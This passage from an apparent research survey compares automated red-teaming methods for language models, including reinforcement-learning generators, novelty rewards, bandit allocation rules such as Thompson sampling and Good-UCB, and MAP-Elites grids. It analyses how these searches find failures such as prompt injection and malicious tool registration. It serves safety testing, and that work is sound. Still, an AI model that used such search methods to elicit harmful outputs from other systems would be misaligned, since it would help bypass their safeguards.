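On four of the six models, random testing reached more groups despite finding fewer failures. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this happens mainly on weaker models, where almost any search finds failures of many kinds, and that STELLAR does best on GPT-5-Chat, where failures are hardest to find. This is plausible, since random testing can only reach many groups when it finds many failures, but STELLAR leads by only two percentage points on GPT-5-Chat. In the navigation experiments, STELLAR matched the other methods on two targets and led by three to nine points on the other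 two.

Sorokin and colleagues also sorted the failures of BMW's own navigation assistant into nine types. An expert who tests such systems said earlier testing had missed two of them: misreading a venue's name and showing the driver technical output. STELLAR found 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second. The simpler methods found the rest, as well as some failures of each of the other seven types, so STELLAR supplied more examples but no type that they had missed.

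In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a larger advantage on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Their search starts from selected examples in six risk categories and uses a language model to write and mutate tests. With a limit of 1,000 tests, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities. Under the same limit, three human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18, and an automated tool called AdvPrompter found 23.

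It is unclear how much of this comes from adapting to results. Without the evolutionary mutation step, the system found 35 vulnerabilities in one of the paper's comparisons and 42 in another. Both figures are well above AdvPrompter's 23, so the starting examples and the instructions for each category probably explain most of the lead. Doubling the limit to 2,000 tests raised the total only from 47 to 49.

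The study's most useful experiment removed the rules that kept the search broad. Without a rule requiring failures across categories, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories. Without a rule requiring varied tests, it found 39 vulnerabilities in four categories, and its diversity score fell from 0.81 to 0.42.

A fixed list can also keep a search from abandoning whole categories. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generated tests for each of the 314 most detailed categories in the AIR taxonomy. The system records how often each way of rewriting a test has succeeded, and a language model uses this record to choose what to try next. On Llama-3-8B, the failure rate was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-curated tests for the same categories. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AutoRedTeamer could rewrite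 or replace tests that did not work.

AutoRedTeamer could still repeat itself within a category. The evidence against this is a plot of embeddings for successful tests from three broader categories, where its tests are spread about as widely as the human-curated ones. The plot is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish variety across all 314 categories.

### Why maximising failures leads to collapse

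Let R(x) be the chance that test x makes the target fail, and π(x) the probability that the generator writes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximises

E[R] = π(x_1)R(x_1) + π(x_2)R(x_2) + …

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest R(x), and it reaches that value only if the generator writes nothing but the most successful test or tests. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) notes that generators trained this way end up writing one high-scoring test with high probability, which is called collapse.

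Suppose a generator can write three tests, each for a different failure mode. The first makes the target fail 90% of the time, and the other two 80%. Writing all three equally often gives an average failure rate of 83.3%, while writing only the first gives 90%. Training for a higher average therefore pushes the generator to drop two of the three failure modes for a gain of less than seven percentage points. Training typically makes tests more likely if they score above the current average and less likely if they score below it, so the two 80% tests become less likely from the start, even though they expose serious weaknesses.

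In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point to a second cause of repetition. The objective doesn't reward a test for being new, so a generator that has found one successful test gets no more reward for finding an equally successful one than for repeating the first. DeepMind's 2022 generator, which kept returning to the word "invisible", got no extra reward for changing the subject.

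Trainers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, mainly to keep the tests readable. If p_ref(x) is the original model's probability of writing x and β is the strength of the penalty, the best generator satisfies

π(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β).

The 90% test gains a factor of e (about 2.7) over each 80% test when β = 0.1, and a factor of e^10 (about 22,000) when β = 0.01. A strong penalty preserves variety but keeps the generator close to a model that may be poor at finding failures. Hong and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied β. They also found that making the generator's word choices more random gave less variety than their own method.

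Another option is to train the generator to write each test with probability proportional to its score, so that π(x) ∝ R(x). The three tests would then get 36%, 32% and 32% of the attempts. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are designed to produce this kind of distribution. But the generator must discover a failure mode before it can sample it in proportion to its score. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that GFlowNet generators still concentrated on a few easy modes.

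Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a generator and a target against each other, and the generator settled on a narrow set of framings. The paper tested two ways of keeping the generator's word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

### Paying for novelty

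Hong and colleagues' remedy is to pay the generator for tests unlike its earlier ones. Leaving out the readability penalty, the reward is

R(x) + λ_1 × B_words(x) + λ_2 × B_meaning(x) + λ_3 × randomness bonus.

B_words is higher when a test shares fewer word sequences with earlier tests, and B_meaning is higher when its embedding is less similar to theirs. The weights λ set how much each bonus counts. A repeated test should earn less each time, until a less successful but more novel test earns more.

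They first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, by having the generator extend film reviews. The failure rate was about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the tests were much more varied. On two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty bonuses also raised the failure rate, probably because the generator explored better and found failures it would otherwise have missed.

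They also found 196 tests that led a Llama 2 chat model to give responses rated toxic by the judge, though the model had given none on an earlier published set of prompts. But the four examples in the paper's main text are odd rather than toxic. In one, the model tells the user that college football is not a real activity, and the judge gave this a 51% chance of being toxic. The search seems to have found some errors by the judge as well as failures of the target model.

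The bonuses also need careful tuning, because too much weight on novelty produces new tests that find no failures. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a similar diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. With some settings, it made training break down.

The novelty bonus can also fade. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, analyse a version that compares each test with the average of all earlier ones. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier tests and a new one has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, where 1 means identical. If the generator then repeats this test 16 times, its average similarity to the history becomes

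(1,000 × 0.2 + 16 × 1) / 1,016 = 0.213.

The bonus has hardly changed, so the generator can keep receiving it for the same test. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each test only with its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 repeats, all 16 neighbours are copies of the test, so the average similarity is 1 and the bonus is at its minimum.

### Treating failure as a requirement

Zhao and colleagues also change the objective. Their method, DiveR-CT, does not try to make the failure score as high as possible. It sets a minimum average score d and maximises diversity subject to that minimum:

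maximise E[D(x)] subject to E[s(x)] ≥ d,

where D(x) is the diversity reward and s(x) is the judge's failure score. In the example with three tests, a minimum of 80% lets the generator write all three equally often. A minimum of 85% means that at least half its tests must be the 90% one, but it can divide the rest between the other two.

To train the generator, they combine the two parts into

E[D(x)] + λ × (E[s(x)] − d).

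The weight λ rises when the average score is below the minimum and falls when it is above, so the generator focuses on failures when it is finding too few and on variety when it has enough. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the tests readable.

The table compares DiveR-CT with the curiosity method at similar failure rates, on a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. The wording score is higher when tests share fewer word sequences. The meaning score uses embeddings to estimate how many distinct tests a set effectively contains.

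| Method | Failure rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT's meaning score is about 45–55% higher than the curiosity method's at each level. Part of the gain comes from the nearest-neighbour bonus. When Zhao and colleagues added a version of this bonus to the curiosity method, its meaning score rose to 0.102 at a failure rate of 48.1%, a little under halfway to DiveR-CT's score.

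Asking for fewer failures also made the results less dependent on a single classifier. Zhao and colleagues scored the tests again with a classifier not used in training. Failure rates fell most for the searches that had optimized most strongly for a high score, and DiveR-CT's rate fell less than those of the other methods.

Each main run of these searches used 256 × 2,000 = 512,000 tests, roughly 500 times as many as a run of STELLAR. That is feasible for a small model on the tester's own computers, but impractical for most testers on a large commercial model or an agent that takes minutes to complete a task.

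### Retraining the target

Yun and colleagues leave the generator's objective alone and change the target, so that failures already found stop paying. Their method, Active Attacks, repeats three steps:

1. Train the generator against the target and save the tests that succeed.
2. Train the target to refuse all the tests saved so far.
3. Reset the generator to its original weights, clear its memory of recent tests, and start again.

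If the first round finds mostly one failure mode, the second step lowers the reward for that mode, and a fresh generator has to find others. After five rounds, variety stopped increasing. The retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%.

To see whether Active Attacks found failures that an ordinary GFlowNet search missed, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target on each method's tests, then tried the other method's tests on it. The copy trained on the ordinary search's tests still failed 31.28% of the tests from Active Attacks, while the copy trained on tests from Active Attacks failed only 0.07% of the ordinary search's tests. Active Attacks had apparently found nearly all the failures the ordinary search had, and many others.

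Yun and colleagues divide the first rate by the second and report a more than 400-fold gain. This ratio exaggerates the improvement because the two rates come from different tests on different copies of the target. It does not mean that Active Attacks found 400 times as many failures.

The method requires permission and access to retrain the target, which outside testers seldom have. Later rounds also test a modified model, so the tester should rerun those tests on the original before attributing any failures to it. Retraining may also only delay the narrowing of the search. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the target slowed the narrowing, but by the 24th iteration the searches with and without updates had converged. Resetting the generator may therefore matter as much as retraining the target.

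### New failures or new wording?

All these remedies depend on a measure of how different the tests are, and a generator can satisfy a poor measure by rewording one idea. In their comparisons, Yun and colleagues found that tests from the curiosity method and the GFlowNet search were fairly far apart by embedding distance, yet many fell into the same few categories. In one set of examples, the GFlowNet generator wrote three versions of a single privacy question.

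They therefore propose a "categorical distance", which is 0 for two tests in the same category and 1 for two tests in different categories. If p_i is the share of tests in category i, the average distance in a large set is about

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_k²).

This measure of variety is 0.04 when 98% of tests fall in one category and 2% in another, however varied their wording. It is 0.9 when tests are split evenly among ten categories. By this measure, Active Attacks produced more varied tests than the older methods.

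Embeddings can also mislead because they mix up what a test asks for with how it tries to get it. *CoFiBreak* (2026) found that embedding distance depends heavily on the request's intent, so the same strategy applied to two unrelated subjects can look like two discoveries. CoFiBreak rewards new strategies directly, and it found 1.6–2.0 times as many successful ones as the strongest rival method. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies tests of AI agents, likewise reports that generators can satisfy diversity terms with variations on a few strategies. The generators' estimated coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped improving as training went on.

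The objection is therefore largely right about the wording and embedding scores used for the curiosity method and DiveR-CT, but it does not show that their gains were only in wording. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a judge that recognised more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity failures, while the other methods with the same judge did not. Training a target on DiveR-CT's tests also made it safer on separate benchmarks than training it on the other methods' tests. Both results suggest some real breadth, but neither measures how many failure modes the search found.

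Category and strategy measures are better, but they depend on a list that someone has written. Categorical distance gives no credit for a second, unrelated weakness in the same category, and CoFiBreak cannot add strategies to its fixed list during a search. PIPETTE tries to avoid relying on such a list by learning its own from successful tests. It rewards a test for using a strategy not yet on the list, but only if the test also makes the target fail. It keeps earlier strategies when it updates the list so that the generator cannot return to an old one and be rewarded for it again.

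## Dividing a fixed test budget among categories

Rewarding a generator for variety changes the tests it writes. A tester can also limit repetition without changing the generator, by using an allocation rule that sets the number of tests for each category based on the failures found so far.

Dividing a fixed test budget among categories is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to learn which one pays best while playing them. For a tester, each machine is an option, such as a risk category or a strategy for writing tests, and each failure is a payout. The tester doesn't know option i's true failure rate, p_i, but does know n_i, the number of tests run for that option, and f_i, the number of failures among them.

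The usual measure of success is regret, the number of failures lost by not spending every test on the best option. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, treat ten writing styles as the options and define regret over T tests as

R(T) = T × p* − E[failures found],

where p* is the failure rate of the best option. In the ten-category example, 1,000 tests in category A should produce 300 failures. Enumeration's 48 failures therefore mean a regret of 252, and the adaptive search's 275 a regret of 25. A search with no regret at all would never leave A, so low regret is a poor goal for a tester who wants breadth.

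### Four allocation rules

Round robin tests each category in turn, whatever the results. This amounts to enumeration with the same number of tests per category, and researchers use it as the baseline for the other rules.

Epsilon-greedy tests the option with the highest observed failure rate, f_i / n_i, with probability 1 − ε, and a random option with probability ε. If ε is 0.3, about 30% of the tests go to randomly chosen options throughout the search.

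The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for options with few tests. It picks the option with the largest value of

f_i / n_i + c × √(ln n / n_i),

where n is the total number of tests so far and the tester chooses c. An option's bonus shrinks each time the rule tests it and grows slowly while it waits, so every option eventually gets another turn.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each category's failure rate. At the start, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n_i tests of category i have produced f_i failures, its distribution is Beta(f_i + 1, n_i − f_i + 1), with mean (f_i + 1) / (n_i + 2). Before each test, Thompson sampling draws one random value from each category's distribution and selects the category with the highest value. Categories with few tests have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest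 value even when their observed failure rates are low.

Suppose a tester in the ten-category example has run 10 tests per category and found three failures in A, one in B and none in the other eight. The distributions are Beta(4, 8) for A, Beta(2, 10) for B and Beta(1, 11) for each of the others, with means of 33.3%, 16.7% and 8.3%. The next test goes to A with a probability of about 70%, to B with 11%, and to one of the other eight with 18%. Three further tests might go like this, with hypothetical draws and results:

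| Test | Highest draw | Result | New distribution | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | B, 0.31 | Pass | Beta(2, 11) | 15.4% |
| 102 | A, 0.36 | Failure | Beta(5, 8) | 38.5% |
| 103 | C, 0.29 | Pass | Beta(1, 12) | 7.7% |

Each result changes only the tested category's distribution. B and C become a little less likely to win the next draw, and A becomes more likely.

Thompson sampling soon almost stops testing categories with few observed failures. After 30 passes and no failures, a category's distribution is Beta(1, 31), and the chance of a draw above 30% is 0.7^31, or about 1 in 63,000. This makes sense if the aim is to find as many failures as possible, because the category almost certainly has a lower failure rate than A. But the 30 passes are very little evidence that the category is safe, since a category with a 1% failure rate has a 74% chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

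The table shows roughly how the other rules would divide 1,000 tests. The UCB figures assume that observed failure rates match the true ones. The epsilon-greedy figures assume that each category gets 10 initial tests and that category A always has the highest observed failure rate after that.

| Rule | Tests in A | Tests in B | Tests in each other category | Expected failures | Categories with a failure |
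|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 | 7.1 |
| UCB, c = 2 | 284 | 105 | 76 | 102 | 6.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 667 | 37 | 37 | 207 | 4.5 |
| UCB, c = 0.5 | 849 | 29 | 15 | 259 | 3.1 |

The value of c matters more here than the choice between UCB and epsilon-greedy. With c = 2, UCB finds twice as many failures as round robin and loses little breadth. With c = 0.5, it behaves almost like the adaptive search in the original example. A reader told only that the tester used UCB therefore learns little about how the search divided its tests.

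### Changing only the rule

Most comparisons of adaptive and fixed testing change several things at once. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, come closer to isolating the allocation rule. They built the system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition between teams attacking and defending AI coding assistants. In their simulations, they applied each rule to the same seven strategies for writing tests. Each run began with 200 round-robin interactions to probe the target, followed by 200 scored interactions with strategies selected by the rule. The epsilon-greedy rule used ε = 0.3, and the UCB rule used c = 2.

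| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

These targets date from 2024, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the comparison between rules is still useful. On Claude, all three adaptive rules raised the failure rate by a factor of about two or more, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

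The advantage on Llama is doubtful. Horal and colleagues report a total of 156 successes for round robin, or 78%, but their figures for the seven strategies add up to 164, or 82%. Using the higher total reduces the gap from seven points to two or three. Even a seven-point gap is slightly smaller than chance could produce with 200 interactions per rule.

A better allocation rule had less to gain on Llama than on Claude. An allocation rule cannot beat round robin by more than the difference between the best option's failure rate and the average. On Llama, five of the seven strategies already succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time under round robin, so choosing among them made little difference. On Claude, one strategy succeeded in over 70% of its scored interactions, while the others that got more than a couple of tests succeeded in about half.

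The rules also differed in how widely they spread interactions across strategies. On Llama, Thompson sampling gave 121 of its 200 scored interactions to one strategy and none to two others. One of those two had succeeded 89% of the time under round robin, slightly above the 86% success rate of the strategy that Thompson sampling favoured. On Claude, it gave 198 of the 200 interactions to a single strategy. UCB used all seven strategies on Llama and Nova Pro and did about as well as Thompson sampling on both.

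Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it kept more strategies in use. But on Claude, UCB also left three strategies with no scored interactions and a fourth with only one. It spread its tests more widely on the other two targets partly because several strategies had similar success rates there.

They ran a further simulation on Llama in which UCB chose the strategy and a separate rule chose among ten categories of harmful request. The failure rates were 84% for round robin, 85% for UCB, 86.5% for Thompson sampling and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. With 200 interactions per rule, the standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest rates is

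√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.875 × 0.125 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The difference itself is also 3.5 points, and it would have to exceed about 6.8 to pass the usual 95% test. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer any of the four rules for choosing categories, although Horal and colleagues adopted epsilon-greedy on the strength of it.

The category rules also had very little data to learn from. Two of the seven strategies did not use categories, and the published shares imply that the rules chose a category in only about 125–150 of the 200 interactions. The rules kept separate records for each of the other five strategies, so those interactions were split among 50 combinations of strategy and category, or about three scored interactions each. UCB spread its tests almost evenly, as expected with so little data. Epsilon-greedy gave 24.2% of its tests to one category,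 but with so few results per combination, it may have favored that category only because the first few scores happened to be high.

The best rule can also depend on how many attempts the tester gets. Ziakas and colleagues compared epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.1, and UCB on six older models, using a simple judge that looked for refusal phrases. On the first attempt at each harmful request, epsilon-greedy had the higher success rate on five of the six models. After ten attempts, UCB was ahead on three, epsilon-greedy was ahead on one, and both reached 100% on the other two. On GPT-4o, the success rate after one attempt was 36.6% for epsilon-greedy and 29.8% for UCB; after ten, it was 85.6% for epsilon-greedy and 93.3% for UCB. With only about 100 requests per model, the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense because exploration uses up early tests to gather information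 that helps later.

Records from earlier tests can help a rule choose better at the start, but they become less useful when the target's defences change. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), trying strategies in order of past success worked on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2 within five attempts. Once the model had a safety filter, this approach worked on only 19%, compared with 25.4% for Thompson sampling starting from the same records.

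### Thompson sampling over risk categories

Researchers at Microsoft have since used Thompson sampling to test much newer models. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into 12 risk categories, including hallucination, prompt injection and refusing too much. The system goes through the categories once, then uses Thompson sampling to choose among them. About every fourth test starts from a stored case, and the others may also use one.

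A language model writes the test within the chosen category. It receives recent results from that category, along with short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five that produced the most serious failures. The new test must differ from recent ones in at least three ways, such as the setting, the language or the user's role. The model can still repeat an older idea once that idea's description is no longer included.

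The stored cases came from three collections: 76 based on security frameworks and similar sources, 760 from established benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 1,000 tests per run on the first two collections and 3,200 on the agent cases. Claude wrote the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses. For comparison, they sent the stored prompts unchanged to each model and used the same judge.

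CART produced a higher failure rate than the stored prompts for every target that had a baseline. On the harmful-request benchmarks, it raised the rate for GLM-5.2 by 15 percentage points. The gap was largest for agents, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures. Results for particular abilities were less uniform. For example, Kimi K2.6's average risk score for following instructions, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 0.17 with CART and 0.52 with the stored prompts.

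These gains do not show how much Thompson sampling, or adaptation in general, contributed. The baseline had no generator, so it never rewrote a test, moved it to a new setting or combined it with another strategy. CART did all of this and also learned from its results. A strong generator that worked through the 12 categories in turn, without seeing any results, might have found many of the same failures. In the earlier work by Wei and colleagues, the method kept most of its lead over rival methods without the evolutionary step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate each component's effect.

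A fairer test would run the same generator twice under round robin, once with feedback and once without, using the same number of tests each time. *RedTWIZ* makes a similar comparison of allocation rules, but on older models and with far fewer tests. For now, CART is evidence that the package as a whole works better than replaying old prompts.

In one CART run of 99 tests, the first pass over the 12 categories found no failures. Test 13 found one, in the category for false statements that spread through later reasoning. If that was the category's second test, the failure moved its distribution to Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 50%, and made it the category CART was most likely to test next. Categories tested only once were at Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 33%.

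Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to just two categories. The other ten categories shared the remaining 29, so they had about four tests each by the end, including the first pass. A category with a 10% failure rate has about a two-in-three chance of showing no failures in four tests, so this run provides very little information about those ten.

In the full experiments, CART also concentrated its tests. On the agent cases, one category, the registration of malicious tools, received the most tests and produced the most failures. On the security-framework cases, most tests went to two categories, false statements that spread and poor expression of uncertainty. Another category had a higher failure rate but got fewer tests. This may be because the published figures combine seven targets, each with its own record of failures, so the combined rate need not match the rate Thompson sampling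 used in any one run.

### The generator and the judge

An allocation rule can use only the tests the generator writes and the verdicts the judge gives. To see how much each matters, Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with every combination of the seven models as generator and judge. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across the 49 combinations.

| Generator | Average over seven judges | Lowest | Highest |
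|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% | 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1% | 22.0% |

They calculate that differences between generators account for 73.9% of the variation, differences between judges for 5.6%, and particular pairings for the remaining 20.5%, and they conclude that the generator matters most. Much of the generators' share comes from GPT-5.5, which found far more failures than any other generator. Without GPT-5.5, the shares are about 40% for generators, 22% for judges and 38% for pairings. Among the other six generators, judges and pairings together therefore account for more of the variation than generators do.

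The failure rate depended heavily on the judge, even for GPT-5.5. With the same target and generator, it was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. A longer search probably would not have closed this gap, because the running failure rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points under each judge over the last 60 of 285 tests.

Two effects could explain the gap. One judge may be stricter than another about the same response. The verdicts also guide later tests, so a different early verdict can lead the search to different tests. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues had all seven judges score Kimi's responses to the same stored prompts. The failure rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. But most of these cases were easy, and judges that agree about an obvious pass may still disagree about a borderline response to a harder test.

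In another check, six models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi played all three roles, and agreed with 98.9% of them. But the reviewers' instructions included the original verdict, which may have influenced them. The run also did not include GPT-5.5's tests, on which the judges' failure rates differed most. Human experts would need to score a sample of those tests to show how many of the failures were real.

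The *RedTWIZ* competition results also suggest that a rule can favor a weaker strategy if it relies on an inaccurate judge. Against one defending model, UCB gave 111 of its 200 tests to a strategy that succeeded 25.2% of the time under the official scoring, and only 69 to one that succeeded 43.5% of the time. UCB relied on the team's own judges, which probably rated the two strategies differently from the official scoring. In a separate check, the team's judge for harmful code had missed a quarter of the failures, and about 12% of the responses it flagged were not failures.

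As with STELLAR, a judge's false alarms in one category can lead the rule to assign more tests to that category. A person could catch some of these errors with little effort by checking a few flagged failures from each category before the rule shifts most of the budget.

### Rewarding new failure modes

Like ordinary reinforcement learning, all four rules do not reward novelty. Suppose every failure in category A belongs to one failure mode, while B's 10% failure rate comes from ten modes that each affect 1% of inputs. Running 100 tests in each category should yield 30 failures from one mode in A and 10 failures from about 6.3 modes in B. Rules that reward failures will still assign most tests to A.

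In an ordinary bandit problem, a good option stays good, and the reward lost by testing a worse one can't be recovered. When only new failure modes count, an option becomes less valuable as the tester finds its modes. A poor choice also does less harm, because the tester can still find the missed modes later.

In *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) designed a rule called Good-UCB for this second problem. They were motivated by power grid security, where operators may have to consider more than 100,000 possible faults and have only minutes to find the dangerous ones, so simulating the same dangerous fault twice doesn't help them.

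In a search for failure modes, Good-UCB picks the option with the largest value of

U_i / n_i + C × √(ln(4t) / n_i).

Here t is the number of the current test, and U_i is the number of modes that have appeared exactly once in the whole search, with that appearance in option i. U_i / n_i is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another test in the option will reveal a new mode. There are probably more modes to find if many have appeared only once, but few if every known mode has appeared many times.

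Suppose the tester has run 50 tests in each category. In A, 15 tests have failed, all in the same mode, so U_A is 0. In B, five tests have failed and revealed four modes, three of them once and one twice, so U_B / n_B is 3 / 50, or 6%. B has six undiscovered modes that each affect 1% of inputs, so the estimate is exactly right in this case. The bonuses are equal because each category has had the same number of tests. Good-UCB therefore picks B next, whereas ordinary UCB would pick A.

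Bubeck and colleagues compare the rule with an ideal tester who always knows which option has the highest chance of producing something new. If no failure mode can occur in more than one option, the rule's expected shortfall in modes found is at most roughly proportional to √(K × t × ln t), where K is the number of options and t is the number of tests. The exact bound has large constants. With ten options, it exceeds the number of tests until t reaches nearly 60,000, so it guarantees nothing for a search of ordinary size.

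They proved a stronger result by also assuming that every option contains the same number of possible items, N, and that each test draws one of them with equal probability. As N grows and the share of interesting items in each option stays fixed, Good-UCB discovers the interesting items as fast as the ideal tester. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, an earlier version by Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), states this result directly in terms of the number of items found at every point in the search.

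The size of the gain over round robin follows from a short calculation. If an option has k undiscovered items, finding the next one takes N / k tests on average. Reducing the number from 300 to 10 therefore takes N × (1/300 + 1/299 + … + 1/11) tests, or approximately N × ln(300 / 10). In general, let q_i be the initial share of interesting items in option i, and suppose the tester wants to leave no more than a share λ undiscovered in any option. The ideal tester needs about

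N × Σ ln(q_i / λ)

tests, where the sum includes only options with q_i above λ. Round robin needs about

N × K × ln(q_max / λ),

because it keeps testing every option until it has finished with the richest one.

Suppose each of the ten categories contains 1,000 equally likely inputs, and every failing input is its own failure mode. Category A has 300 modes, B has 100, and the other eight have 10 each. To leave at most 10 modes undiscovered in any category, the ideal tester needs about 1,000 × (ln 30 + ln 10), or 5,700 tests. Round robin needs about 34,000, six times as many. If all ten categories had the same number of modes, both would need the same number of tests.

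In simulations with seven options of very unequal richness, Good-UCB clearly beat round robin, but with small N it was well behind the ideal tester. It also beat round robin in an example that broke all three assumptions. The constant C must be chosen carefully. The proof of the general bound uses a value of about 4.2, but in a search of a thousand tests that would make the bonus overwhelm the estimates, and the rule would divide its tests almost evenly. Bubeck and colleagues used 0.5 in their main simulation and 0.02–0.1 when interesting items were rarer.

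AI testing also breaks the assumptions, because one weakness, such as ignoring the end of a long request, can cause failures in many categories. When options overlap like this, even the ideal tester's method is no longer the best. Bubeck and colleagues give an example with three options and two tests. Option 1 always reveals mode X. Option 2 reveals X or Y, and option 3 reveals X or Z, with a 40% probability for each mode. The greedy choice is to start with option 1, which gives the best chance of an immediate discovery but reveals an average of only 1.40 modes after two tests. Testing options 2 and 3 instead reveals an average of 1.44. The difference is small here, but it shows that a greedy choice can use up a test on a mode that other options could have revealed.

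Good-UCB also assumes that each option keeps producing tests from the same distribution. A generator that learns from its results, as CART's does, keeps changing that distribution, so Good-UCB is better suited to a fixed generator or a large pool of prewritten tests for each category.

The hardest practical requirement of Good-UCB is grouping failures into modes while the search is still running. *RedTWIZ*, *Red-Bandit* and *CART* avoid this by rewarding failures, which requires only a verdict from the judge. Good-UCB can lose its advantage if the grouping procedure splits modes too finely. For example, if the procedure counts the 15 failures in A as 15 modes because their wording differs, U_A / n_A rises from 0 to 30%, which is A's failure rate, and the rule goes back to testing A.

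## Searching for the worst failure in every category

Quality-diversity search uses the grid from enumeration and treats each cell as a kind of failure, so unlike Good-UCB, it doesn't need to group failures as it goes. It fills the grid adaptively, looking for the worst failure it can find in each cell and building new tests from ones that worked in other cells.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

The best-known method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed for engineering problems such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. For AI testing, the steps are:

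1. Choose the descriptors, which are the features that define the grid, and divide each into a few values.
2. Run some random tests and place each in the cell that matches its features. If several land in one cell, keep only the one with the highest failure score.
3. Pick a stored test at random and alter it.
4. Run the new test and have the judge score the response.
5. Store the new test if its cell is empty or if it beats the test already there. Otherwise, discard it.
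6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Researchers call the set of stored tests the archive. Suppose a tester builds one for a car's navigation assistant by crossing three venue types with two request styles. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a failure. The archive starts with four tests, and the search makes three updates.

| Update | Stored test picked | Change | New test's cell | Score | Result |
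|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polite, bar (0.6) | Switch to slang | Slang, bar | 0.8 | Replaces a test that scored 0.3 |
| 2 | Slang, bar (0.8) | Ask for a restaurant | Slang, restaurant | 0.4 | Stored, because the cell was empty |
| 3 | Polite, bar (0.6) | Switch to different slang | Slang, bar | 0.7 | Discarded, because the cell holds 0.8 |

The grid now looks like this, with arrows marking the changes:

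| | Polite | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.2 | empty → 0.4 |
| Bar | 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| Bakery | empty | 0.1 |

Given the same seven tests and room for four, a search with a single objective would keep the tests that scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which are three requests for bars and one for a restaurant. MAP-Elites compares each test only with others in its own cell, so it discards the test that scored 0.7 and keeps the slang request for a bakery, which scored 0.1. This prevents the search from collapsing into a single cell and leaves the weak bakery test available for later changes.

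Unlike enumeration, this search can adapt a test that the target failed in one cell to find failures in others. Suppose the target fails 1% of freshly written tests in every cell of a 100-cell grid. Finding a failure in every cell with fresh tests takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 tests on average. If the target fails 10% of tests adapted from one it failed in another cell, the first failure still takes 100 tests on average, but each of the other 99 cells takes only 10, for a total of 1,090. Adapting tests reduces the total only if the target fails adapted tests more often than fresh ones.

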